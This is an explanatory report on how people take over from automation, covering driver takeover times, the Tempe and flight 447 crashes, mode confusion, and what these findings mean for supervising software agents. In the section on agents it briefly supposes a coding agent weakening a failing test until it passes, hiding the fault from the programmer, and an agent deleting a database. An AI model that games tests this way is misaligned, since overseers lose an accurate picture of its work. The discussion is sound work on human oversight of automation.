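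For about ten seconds after the automation switched off, drivers made few steering corrections. The number then rose sharply and became steady only after 35 to 40 seconds. A car at 70 miles per hour travels more than a kilometre in that time. When the automation switched off because drivers were looking away, their gaze also kept wandering for up to 40 seconds.

These times are compatible with the average of 2.72 seconds because Zhang and colleagues timed the first action, usually after a warning of danger, whereas Merat and colleagues tracked how well people drove on a gently curving road. As Eriksson points out in his thesis, Merat and colleagues also gave no warning before control changed hands, which probably lengthened the delay.

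Forty seconds may not be a fixed human limit. All the participants had already taken part in two related experiments, so they knew the simulator well. The paper reports results for 37 people, but 46 completed the experiment and 12 of them had missing data, which should leave 34. Unsteady steering is also not necessarily dangerous on an empty road. The experiment does show that a driver can have her hands on the wheel for some time before she drives as well as usual.

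A quick reaction can make things worse. In 2009, the autopilot on Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic, probably because ice had blocked the airspeed sensors. Less than two seconds after the warning sounded, one of the two pilots at the controls said he had taken over. Within another second he had pulled the control stick three-quarters of the way back, and the aircraft began to climb steeply. A stall warning followed about three seconds later. The pilots never worked out what had happened, and the aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes later.

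By the standards used for car takeovers, this would have been an excellent result. Eriksson's analysis of the accident focuses on what the pilots could see. Nothing on their displays showed that the speed sensors had failed, so they had control of the aircraft without knowing why the autopilot had disconnected. One message about maximum speed could also have led them to think they were flying too fast.

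### The out-of-the-loop problem

In the 1970s and 1980s, many factories and power stations automated their normal operation and kept a person to deal with emergencies. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that this arrangement takes away what the person needs to deal with an emergency.

Operators lose skill when they only watch. An experienced operator can bring a chemical process to a new temperature with a few well-timed adjustments, but after only watching for long enough, she becomes more like a beginner, who overshoots and has to correct. When she has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the job calls for more skill than normal. The first generation of supervisors could rely on what they had learned as manual operators, but Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have that experience.

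The operator also loses her knowledge of the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They used this time to form predictions and plans, which takes longer than reading the dials. Someone who has to take over at once must act without them.

People are bad at constant monitoring, so it doesn't reliably solve the problem. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them write down readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task", because if a company installed a computer to make better decisions than the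 operator, she has no good way to judge whether those decisions are right.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people work on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions, until the program failed. People who understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do by themselves. How much understanding they lost depended on how much control they had kept while the program was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was that people had shifted from actively working out answers to passively receiving them.

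*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments and ranked the systems by degree of automation, the combined measure that Wickens later defended. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, people using more highly automated systems performed worse and understood less of what was happening. These losses were most likely when the system chose actions as well as analysing information.

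This finding fits the four-stage model of automation well and suggests that designers can automate a good deal of searching and sorting before takeovers suffer much. It may not hold everywhere, since Jamieson and Skraaning reported in 2020 that they had looked for the same trade-off among professional nuclear operators in realistic simulators and found none. These operators have training and procedures that laboratory participants lack. Drivers are probably closer to the laboratory participants, because they may never have practised a takeover.

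### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test an automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

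| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle. |
| The next few seconds | It kept changing the classification and discarded her previous movements each time, so it did not predict that she would cross its path. |
| 1.2 seconds | It recognised that a collision was imminent, but a built-in delay stopped it from braking for one second. |
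| About 1 second | The operator looked back at the road. |
| 0.2 seconds | The delay ended. The system sounded an alert and began to slow the car. |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator took hold of the steering wheel, which switched the system off. |

The alert gave the operator 0.2 seconds, less than a third of the shortest average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found in any experiment, and she braked only after the impact. The alert came too late to save Herzberg, whose only remaining protection was that the operator might notice her without it.

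Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. They counted on the operator to step in during that second if the danger was real. She had repeatedly looked down at her phone during the trip. The NTSB concluded that if she had been paying attention, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash, or at least make it less severe.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also looked closely at Uber's role in giving her this job, whereas its report on flight 006 had not examined the employer in the same way. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had previously put two people in each test car but had cut this to one. A camera recorded the operators, but managers rarely looked at the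 video.

One could have predicted from Bainbridge's argument that somebody in this job would stop watching, but not that this operator would look at a phone. The two explanations are compatible because a company can expect an operator to follow its phone policy and still be at fault for a safety plan that works only if a person watches an uneventful road for hours.

### Warning earlier

The most obvious remedy is to give drivers more time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time is enough. Many researchers have given distracted drivers seven seconds to take over, but some articles suggest that this is too short for people to understand the situation. The recommended times range from 5 to 15 seconds.

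Liang and colleagues propose that a car should adapt the budget to the driver:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre after her first action and covers errors in the prediction. In the articles that recommend a budget, the average takeover time is 2.65 seconds and the average buffer is 6.00 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, the car would have to warn the driver about 270 metres before the problem. If it predicts that a drowsy driver will need 10 seconds, it would have to warn her 500 metres ahead with the same buffer.

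These averages are only a rough guide, because researchers used different criteria for a good takeover. Some looked for few collisions, while others asked people what they liked. In one study, older participants preferred 45 seconds to 15. Takeover time is also difficult to predict, since the car has to estimate it before the driver has done anything.

Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve as the time budget grows beyond the predicted takeover time, but get worse if it becomes unnecessarily long. A driver who sees nothing wrong may take an early warning for a false alarm and ignore it. The car could reduce this risk by explaining the warning, for example that roadworks begin in 500 metres.

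Whether a car can warn its driver early depends on the problem. Navigation services already have data on many roadworks and every motorway exit, so Eriksson saw little reason for short warnings in those cases. They have no advance data on a mattress that falls off a lorry. Zhang and colleagues recommend sensors with a longer range and cars that pass information to each other, and expect less from new kinds of warning signal.

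Some cars warn the driver far too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, published in 2025, describes tests of two real cars in situations where their automated steering reached its limit. In the runs that ended with the car leaving its lane, one car warned the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. The paper treats 2.72 seconds as the minimum a driver needs, but that figure is an average, so many drivers would need longer.

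### Keeping the driver attentive

A car can use a camera to check whether the driver is looking at the road. In Merat's experiment, one system switched off when the driver looked away, and by the third time this happened, about half of the drivers had learned to keep their eyes on the road. But each time the system switched off, it gave control to a distracted driver. It would be safer for the car to keep driving while it got the driver's attention.

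A driver can watch the road and still fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had drivers on a test track supervise a car that steered and kept its distance very reliably, until it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 crashed while looking straight at what was in front of them, and a camera would have classified all 21 as attentive. They seem to have expected the car to avoid the object.

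Another approach is to keep people involved by giving them part of the work. The results from Endsley and Kiris support this, and so does the finding that losses grow when a machine starts to choose actions. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator instead. This would maintain their skill, but they would not learn much from it about the state of the process on another day.

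Regular manual driving seems to help drivers take over. Drivers in Merat's experiment steered more steadily after switch-offs that came every six minutes than after switch-offs triggered by where they were looking. Part of that difference may come from the experiment's design, since the gaze-based system always switched off when the driver was distracted and the timed system did not. Merat and colleagues also admitted that regular switch-offs are not very practical, and few people would buy a self-driving car that makes them drive for one minute in every seven.

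Keeping operators involved requires giving them real work. Bainbridge cited a study in which computer assistance made a system perform worse, because the operator still made all the decisions and also had to check the computer. She also advised against creating artificial failures to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting the machine.

### A car that can stop by itself

These remedies make a good takeover more likely, but none guarantees one. The remaining option is a machine that stays safe when nobody responds. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. That excludes an aircraft in flight, but a car can usually slow down and stop.

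UN Regulation 157, which came into force in 2021, set the first international rules for conditionally automated driving systems. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, originally at speeds of up to 60 kilometres per hour and, since a later amendment, up to 130. When the system is about to reach an operating limit, it must issue a request for the driver to take over, called a transition demand, which follows a set sequence.

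| Time since the demand began | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Warns the driver and keeps driving, possibly at a lower speed |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Adds a warning that the driver can feel, and keeps intensifying the demand |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not taken over, starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it turns on the hazard lights and brakes to a stop |

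The car may start the manoeuvre sooner if it has a severe fault. It normally brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. At 130 kilometres per hour, it would travel about 360 metres in the first ten seconds and another 160 while braking. If the car knows about an event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must begin the demand early enough to stop before reaching it, which in this example means at least 520 metres away.

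Under the regulation, the car must normally give the driver at least ten seconds to take over before it begins to stop. Ten seconds would be a poor estimate of how long everyone needs, because some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers took more than twice as long, and Merat's needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily. Having the car stop if the driver doesn't take over comes close to Zilberstein's condition that whoever is in control must always be able to handle the situation.

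The regulation also requires the system to monitor the driver, regularly finding at least two signs that she is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it can't, it warns her, and if that doesn't work within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. When she takes hold of the wheel in response to a demand, the system checks that she is attentive before handing over control. The system must also brake or steer to respond to an imminent collision, even if it has already asked the driver to take over, whereas Uber's test car left that response to its operator.

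A car stopped in a motorway lane is still a hazard to the traffic behind it. The regulation also can't ensure that a driver who responds after three seconds has understood what is happening. A glance at the road satisfies the attention check, but looking at the road did not ensure that drivers in Victor's experiment understood the situation.

Driverless taxis avoid some of these problems because they have no driver to alert. When a Waymo taxi can't interpret something, it can send a question to a person in a remote centre, such as whether a lane is closed. The person gives advice, and the car continues to drive itself. This is safer than remote driving, in which the person steers over a network connection and has to regain situation awareness through a screen. Germany began allowing remote driving under temporary rules in December 2025.

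Remote assistance can still fail when many cars need it at once. In the same month, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. According to Waymo, so many cars asked at the same time that answers came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion. The cars had stopped safely, as they should, but they blocked other people.

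### From drivers to people who supervise software agents

Takeover times measured in driving simulators, and findings about handheld devices or vibrating seats, have little to do with supervising a coding agent, because the programmer doesn't need to put down a phone and find the brake pedal. She also usually has no equivalent of a time budget. If the agent stops at a failing test while she is at lunch, the files will be in the same state when she returns.

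A programmer taking over from an agent needs much longer to understand the situation than a driver does. The driver has to find out where the other cars are, while the programmer may have to read changes to forty files and work out why the agent made them. She is more like Bainbridge's operators who came in half an hour before their shift. Nothing forces her to act before she has finished reading, but reading uses up time that the agent was supposed to save, so she may be tempted to skip it. Measuring how fast she responds would miss this problem. It would be better to test whether she can explain what the agent has done before she continues the work.

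Bainbridge's warning about skill applies to her too, because a programmer who has only reviewed code for two years may struggle when the agent gets stuck on the hardest part. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a series of blog posts by a software practitioner, extends Bainbridge's argument to office workers who oversee AI agents. The extension is plausible, but it rests on analogy. The experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined are older than today's agents, and losses of the same size may not appear in programming.

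Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a fault, as the autopilot did on flight 006. A coding agent can similarly hide a fault by weakening a failing test until it passes. The programmer then sees a successful result and has no reason to take over. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. For the coding agent, that would mean stopping and reporting the failing test.

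An agent can delete a database faster than a person can read the command, and a stop button will not help once the command has run. Bainbridge wrote that industrial failures that unfold within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For an agent, this means limiting what it can delete, keeping a backup, or requiring approval beforehand, although people who see too many approval requests stop reading them.

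Stopping is not always safe for an agent either. If it stops halfway through moving customer records from one database to another, it may leave some records in both and others in neither. The agent needs an equivalent of the minimum risk manoeuvre, such as finishing the current batch or restoring the old database, before it waits for a person. Someone who supervises twenty agents may also face the same problem as Waymo's remote staff. If a shared password expires, all twenty may stop safely and ask for help in the same minute.

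## Knowing who is in control and what the system is doing

A driver can take over in time and still do the wrong thing because she misunderstands what the car is doing. Mode confusion is the belief that a system is in one operating state, or mode, when it is in another. People often don't notice the mistake because everything they see can fit the wrong belief until they press a button or a pedal.

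### Two diagrams that disagree

Engineers describe a machine with modes by drawing a state diagram, which shows the modes and the events that switch the machine between them. The person using the machine also has a mental model of its modes, usually a simpler one that she has pieced together from the manual, the display and whatever she used before.

Suppose a woman's new electric car has a driving aid with three modes, and she has set its speed to 40 miles per hour.

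| Mode | What the car does | Effect of a tap on the accelerator | What ends the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Leaves the speed to her | The car rolls forward a little, then slows | She presses the cruise button, which starts Cruise |
| Cruise | Drives at 40, or slower behind another car | The car speeds up briefly, then returns to 40 | She brakes, which leads to Manual, or the car stops behind traffic, which leads to Hold |
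| Hold | Keeps the brakes on | The car returns to Cruise and accelerates towards 40 | She taps the accelerator, or she brakes, which leads to Manual |

The system switches from Cruise to Hold without a command from her. A cruise light on the dashboard is lit in Cruise and off in the other two modes.

Her old car had no Hold, and its cruise control switched off at low speed. The diagram in her head therefore has only two modes, and a car that has stopped in traffic is in Manual. While she waits in a queue, her car is stationary and shows no cruise light, which fits both diagrams. Then the car in front turns off the road, leaving a few metres clear before a pedestrian crossing. She taps the accelerator to move up, expecting her car to roll forward and slow down. Instead, it returns to Cruise, detects no vehicle ahead and accelerates towards 40.

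Her mistake began when the traffic stopped, but only the tap exposed it. If she had braked first, both diagrams would have ended in Manual, and she could have driven for months without learning that Hold existed.

Something similar contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990, an example used in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993). When the aircraft was within 200 feet of its target altitude, selecting a lower altitude also switched it to a mode called open descent, in which the engines idle and the autopilot ignores programmed altitude limits. The crew discovered the change ten seconds before impact, too late to recover. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know he was inside the 200-foot band, where the same selection had a different effect.

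### What pilots missed

In the 1980s, airliners acquired flight management systems, computers that have many modes and can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing. Nadine Sarter and David Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 percent said it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots with complaints may have been more likely to reply, so these percentages may be too high, but the pilots' descriptions are still informative.

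Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. Most often, a pilot had selected a fixed rate of climb or descent that pushed the airspeed out of its permitted range. The system then changed modes to protect the speed, and the aircraft could start to climb or descend at a very different rate.

Pilots can report on a questionnaire only the surprises they noticed, so Sarter and Woods built troublesome situations into a 60-minute simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Of the 20 airline pilots, 14 had experience with this kind of cockpit, averaging about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training for it. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control. An observer took notes and introduced failures, and the pilots answered questions during quiet moments.

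Most pilots handled routine jobs such as changing the route without difficulty, but they did much worse in unusual situations.

| Situation | What the pilot needed to know | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots | The automatic throttle will push the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it | 16 of 20 left out the disconnection when they described the procedure |
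| Monitoring the takeoff | Two messages show what the automatic throttle is doing | 5 of 20 expected both |
| Leaving the automatic approach mode to avoid traffic | Three methods work, and pressing the approach button again is not one of them | 3 of 20 knew all three, and 7 knew none |
| Losing the radio signal that guides the descent | An indicator disappears from the display | Some took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display |

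During takeoff, the automatic throttle controls the engines below 64 knots, and the pilot can override it by hand above that speed. Pulling the throttle levers back therefore has a lasting effect at 70 knots but not at 40. Three of the pilots who got this wrong could describe the active modes correctly when asked, but had not used that knowledge to choose an action.

Pilots also gave the system new targets without activating a mode that would follow them. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, as did two of the 14 experienced pilots. Sarter and Woods compare this to giving a new altitude to a colleague, who would understand that the plane should fly to it.

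The experiment probably overstates some of the danger. The pilots described the abandoned takeoff without carrying it out, and in a real one they might have felt the levers moving forward. But they were trained professionals who already used the system or soon would, and some did not know how much they were missing. "I never knew that I did not know this", one said afterwards. Sarter and Woods blame gaps in the pilots' understanding, as well as displays that scattered the signs of the current mode across several instruments.

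### Air France flight 447

Modes can also change because something has failed. This happened on 1 June 2009 on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. A pilot took over almost at once, but the crew never worked out what had happened. The A330's computers turn the pilots' stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, following a set of rules that Airbus calls a law. In normal law, the computers limit the angle at which the wings meet the air, so a pilot who pulls the stick all the way back can't stall the aircraft. Alternate law, which takes over after certain failures, doesn't have that protection, so the same pull can cause a stall.

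The 2012 report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructs the flight from its recorders. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60, and the flight controls changed from normal to alternate law. One co-pilot took the controls and raised the nose.

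Eleven seconds later, the other co-pilot said they had lost the speeds, and then mentioned alternate law. He read out further messages in a disorganised way and repeatedly asked his colleague to descend. The left-hand speed display was working again within half a minute of failing. But at 2:10:51 a stall warning began and sounded for 54 seconds, while the pilot flying increased thrust and kept raising the nose. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither co-pilot mentioned the warning, and the A330 does not directly show its pilots the angle between the wings and the airflow.

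The warning then stopped, although the aircraft was still deeply stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The measured speeds were so low that the computers rejected them as invalid, which silenced the warning. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, which is how a pilot recovers from a stall, the speeds became valid and the warning came back. Anyone relying on the warning could have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

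The pilots also lost track of who was flying. At 2:11:37, the co-pilot in the left seat said "controls to the left" and took priority, which disables the other stick. His colleague took priority back almost immediately without saying so. Two minutes later, both pilots were moving their sticks at once. The aircraft hit the ocean at 2:14:28, and everyone on board died.

Mode confusion explains only part of this. One co-pilot had correctly named the law, and it isn't clear from the recording whether the other still expected the protection to work. They never established that the aircraft had stalled. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the BEA's list of causes, which includes both the inconsistent speeds and "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". According to Flying's *The Final Chapter*, the BEA recommended better training, clearer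 announcements on the instruments and a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds.

### Checking an interface before anyone uses it

In 2002, Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion in Israel published a method for finding this kind of mismatch on paper. The analyst needs the machine's state diagram, the diagram that a user would form from the display and the manual, and a list of the differences between modes that matter for the task. The analyst then runs both diagrams through the same events and records every combination of states that can arise.

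| Event | The machine's mode | The mode in the driver's diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The car starts | Manual | Manual |
| She presses the cruise button | Cruise | Cruise |
| The traffic stops | Hold | Manual |
| She taps the accelerator | Cruise | Manual |

The check fails at the third event, before she touches the pedal. A computer can search every possible order of events this way, including orders that no test driver would think to try.

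Degani and Heymann also look for cases where the machine responds to an action that should do nothing according to the user's diagram, and cases where the diagram contains a change that the machine won't make. Sarter and Woods's pilots made the second kind of mistake when they expected that pressing the approach button again would switch off the approach mode.

A better manual would solve only part of the problem. Even a driver who understands Hold sees the same dashboard in Hold and Manual, so she has to remember whether she stopped the car or it stopped itself. A separate light for Hold would remove the ambiguity. The method can also identify what a display can leave out. For example, the car might use one program for an open road and another for following traffic, but if every pedal press has the same effect under both, a single cruise light is enough. Heymann and Degani later developed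 a procedure for generating the simplest display that passes the check.

They demonstrated the original method on the autopilot of a commercial aircraft. Other researchers have used related techniques. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu review how formal verification, which proves mathematically whether a model has a given property, can find potential mode confusion. But the proof covers only the model, which engineers have to keep small enough to analyse. It also can't show that anyone will look at the display. The pilots who lost the descent signal, for example, had the information they needed in front of them for minutes.

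### Fewer modes and clearer signals

Sarter and Woods's most direct advice is to reduce the number and complexity of modes. The flight management system they studied had at least five ways of changing altitude, and pilots became proficient with only some of its options. But manufacturers add modes because different customers want them, or because each is efficient in some situation. The driving aid could drop Hold and return to Manual whenever the car stopped, but then the car might roll backwards on a hill.

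If a mode has to stay, the system should at least signal when it starts. Pilots and drivers already have a lot to look at, so Sarter and Woods suggest signals that people can hear or feel. They cite a 1992 test by Abigail Sellen, Gordon Kurtenbach and William Buxton with a text editor in which the same keys either typed text or gave commands. People changed modes with the keyboard or a foot pedal, with or without a visual sign of the current mode. Both the pedal and the visual sign reduced errors, but the pedal helped more.

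In a second experiment, a pedal that people had to keep pressed worked better than one that locked in place. The researchers concluded that people are less likely to forget a mode when they have to maintain it themselves. This approach suits short modes, such as moving a robot arm only while a trigger is held, but would be impractical for a mode that lasts through a ten-hour flight.

A handover should be confirmed as well as announced, because the other party may not hear the announcement. Flight instructors teach a three-step exchange in which one pilot offers the controls, the other says she has them, and the first confirms it. The co-pilots of flight 447 left out most of this exchange. A machine can follow the same rule by keeping control until the person confirms she has taken it, if the machine can still handle the situation.

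Sarter and Woods consider extending this to "management by consent", in which every person and machine on the team must agree to any input before it takes effect. Everyone would then know how the system had reached its current mode. But they object that automation is supposed to reduce people's work, and checking every input would increase it. It seems more sensible to require agreement only when control changes hands, and to let a person take over in an emergency without the machine's consent.

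### Feeling who is steering

The controls themselves can show who is steering. In a car with force feedback, a lane-keeping system turns the steering wheel with a motor, and the driver feels which way it is pushing and how hard. She can let the wheel turn or push back. If the system pushes left and she holds the wheel still, she can feel the opposing force without looking at a display. When the push fades, she can feel that she is steering by herself.

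A joystick without force feedback doesn't let the user feel how much control the machine has. In the blending formula, the machine's share of control, α, can rise from 0.1 to 0.9 while the joystick feels exactly the same. Similarly, the two sticks in an A330 are not linked, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. If both move their sticks, the computers add the two inputs unless one pilot takes priority. Sarter and Woods warned in 1993 that designers were removing physical cues, such as throttle levers that move.

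In 2012, David Abbink, Mark Mulder and Erwin Boer reviewed the experiments on force feedback. They found good evidence that it can make steering more accurate, reduce the driver's effort and lessen the need to look at displays. They found little evidence about long-term problems such as overreliance. A person can feel the feedback only while holding the control, and the captain of flight 006 was not holding it.

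### The state of a software agent

A software agent has no steering wheel for its user to feel, and showing her the name of a single mode would not be enough, because she needs to know several things at once.

| What the user needs to know | What can happen if she is wrong |
|---|---|
| Whether it is running | She edits a file that the agent is about to overwrite |
| Whether it is waiting for her | She goes to lunch, and the agent does nothing for an hour |
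| Whether something has blocked it | She waits for a result that can't arrive because a login has failed |
| Whether it has finished | She closes her laptop and interrupts a job in the background |
| Which permissions are live | She thinks she approved one command, but she approved every similar command for the session |
| Which actions she can't undo | She restores the old files, but the agent has already emailed a client |

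Under *ADEPTS* (2025), a design framework for agents, an agent should track its progress and show its status so that the user can understand the situation or resume control. Some current tools fall short even on the second row of the table. *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) studied programmers who use software that reads the screen aloud. When the coding assistant needed approval for a command, they heard "Action required: Run command in terminal", but announcements of "Progress" then continued, so it was unclear that the assistant was waiting for them. One programmer could hear that the assistant was processing but couldn't tell whether it was running code or starting to make fixes.

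This interface would fail Degani and Heymann's check, because the user hears "Progress" both when the assistant is working and when it is waiting. Adding more announcements would not fix this, and some of the programmers already found continuous notifications distracting. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a clearer design in a robot agent called Thea, which has one tool for asking a question and waiting for the answer, and another for sending a notification without waiting. An interface could display the two differently, so the user knows whether the agent is waiting for her.

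People who can see the screen also lose track of what the system is doing. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2025) had 14 people use a prototyping tool to design agents for a website and run them in a browser. Many lost track of whether the agent was running, had hit an error, had stopped or was waiting, even though they had chosen how it would interact with users. The tool was experimental, so the result doesn't show how often this happens with commercial agents.

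Agents that run in a terminal, a text window for typing commands, usually show their state in words such as "working" or "waiting". *The Signal Rail* (2026) points out that this helps only if the user is reading. It proposes a moving pattern in a single row of the terminal that users are meant to learn to recognise without reading the label. As a caution, it cites evidence that people correctly identified only about a third of the light signals tested on smart speakers. A pattern might attract attention from across the room, but the word should stay beside it.

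Permissions and background activity are harder to show than whether the agent is running. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. The practitioners understood an agent mainly through what they could observe and review, such as its outputs, file changes, logs and written reasoning. They were less sure how it made decisions, how it used their data and what else it did in the background. Salerno and colleagues recommend making it clearer which actions users can reverse, and separating what an agent is allowed to do from what the user meant it to do.

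Designers could check part of this formally. Ordinary software around the language model usually tracks whether the agent is running and what it is permitted to do. An agent with four running states and ten on/off permissions has 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 possible combinations. A computer can check them all, but no user could learn them, so the display has to show only the few that matter for the next action. These combinations don't include which action the language model will choose, so even a perfect display of permissions shows only what the agent could do.

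Salerno and colleagues asked people what they understood but did not test that understanding. Sarter and Woods found more problems in the simulator than surveys had led them to expect, and tests may well reveal more problems than surveys among programmers too. A researcher could pause an agent at random moments and ask the user which commands it may run without asking, or which of its last ten actions she could undo. Sarter and Woods criticised a similar method for pilots because the questions show people what to pay attention to. They preferred to build events into the test that only someone who understood the situation would handle correctly. For an agent, a researcher could leave an old permission active, give the user a task that makes that permission dangerous, and see whether she switches it off before the agent starts.

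## Handing control back and changing the task midway

Like a person taking over, a machine that gets control back has to continue a task that somebody else has been working on, and its record of that task may be out of date. Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center met this problem in the 1990s with robots that did most of a job alone and let a person steer the difficult parts. In a 1997 symposium paper, *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*, Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues warned that such a robot lacks information about what the person has changed and which steps are finished. The person might forget to secure a fastener that the next step relies on. More often, they thought, the difference would be subtle, such as a tool left at a slightly different angle.

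### Monitoring the person's work

Their remedy reuses software that the robot already has. A robot that works alone needs some routines to act, such as closing a gripper, and others to check through its sensors that the action worked. Kortenkamp and colleagues kept the two kinds separate. When a person takes over a step, the acting routines stop but the checking routines keep running, so the software can mark each step as done when the person completes it. They described this as the robot "watching and thinking, but not doing". Some steps need a different sensor when a person does them. For example, if a device's electrical control fails and a person flips a manual switch instead, the robot can watch the switch with a camera.

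In one example, a robot on a simulated space station has to pick up a light with its left arm and stow it in a pouch. The user chooses to steer the grasp but moves the right arm by mistake, and it picks up a fire extinguisher. The software is still checking for a left-arm grasp, so the robot waits. The user notices, grasps the light with the left arm and tells the robot to take over, and the robot stows the light. Its memory now also records that the right arm is holding a fire extinguisher, because the routine for user-steered grasps includes a camera check of the other arms.

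When the robot regains control, it checks only what the person's actions are likely to have affected, because inspecting everything would take too long. After a manual grasp, for example, it checks every arm.

This works only for mistakes that a programmer has foreseen, such as the wrong arm, for which someone had to write an extra camera check. If a user knocked a tool off a shelf, the robot's memory might not record the change. Kortenkamp and colleagues therefore also wanted regular checks for unexpected changes, and a way for the user to report changes that the sensors can't detect. The user would need to see what was in the robot's memory to know what to correct. The paper describes early work and gives no error rates, but most of its advice applies to software agents almost unchanged.

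### A half-finished booking form

In the earlier travel example, the agent must get the traveller home by nine tomorrow morning for under $400 and ask before paying. The agent fills in the form for a $310 flight that lands tonight, picks a seat and gets her approval to buy. Before it clicks "buy", she takes over the browser. She switches to a $345 flight that lands at 9:40 tomorrow morning, types in her passport number and removes the travel insurance. Then she tells the agent to continue.

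An agent that simply went on to the next step in its plan would click "buy", using her approval for one flight to pay for another.

| What the agent has from before | What it should do now | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The contents of the form and the total price | Re-read them | She may have changed fields that the agent had finished, and the website may have changed others in response |
| Its list of completed steps | Re-read the page and correct the list | The passport number is now done, but the choice of seat is not |
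| The seat it picked | Discard it | It was on the other flight |
| Her approval to buy | Discard it | It covered a different flight at a different price |
| The passport number and the removal of insurance | Keep them | Starting again with an empty form would undo her work |
| The $400 limit and the rule about asking before paying | Keep them | Nothing she did conflicts with them |
| The nine o'clock deadline | Ask her about it | The new flight misses it by 40 minutes |

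Re-reading the page can't explain the last row, because the form looks the same whether her meeting moved or she misread the arrival time. The robot on the space station had the same limitation, because its camera could show where the fire extinguisher was but not whether the user wanted it there.

Coding agents have a version of this problem that is easier to prevent. If a programmer fixes a function while the agent is paused, the agent may resume with an older copy of the file and delete her fix by writing that copy back. The software around the agent can check whether the file has changed since the agent last read it and, if so, make the agent read it again.

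### When the user changes the request

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, April 2026) tests a narrower case, in which the user changes the request but doesn't touch the page. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, adapts 165 tasks on realistic copies of websites such as an online shop, a map and a discussion forum. For each task, a language model wrote a faulty first request and a follow-up message that repaired it, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Each follow-up supplies a missing detail (an addition), corrects a wrong one (a revision) or withdraws an unnecessary condition (a retraction).

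Each agent first worked through the faulty request without interruption. The researchers then replayed that run, inserted a message with the user's correction 60 percent of the way through, and let the agent continue. They judged both runs against the corrected request. The agent never received the correction in the first run, so that run's score shows how often an agent would succeed by ignoring the user.

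The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed with the message and, in brackets, without it, based on the paper's counts. The captions for revisions and retractions have two labels swapped, but the paper's graphs make clear which is which. All six models date from 2025, and the paper gives two names for its Qwen3 model.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
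| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 (13) | 54 (2) | 52 (30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 (13) | 41 (4) | 39 (26) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 (8) | 37 (5) | 38 (18) |
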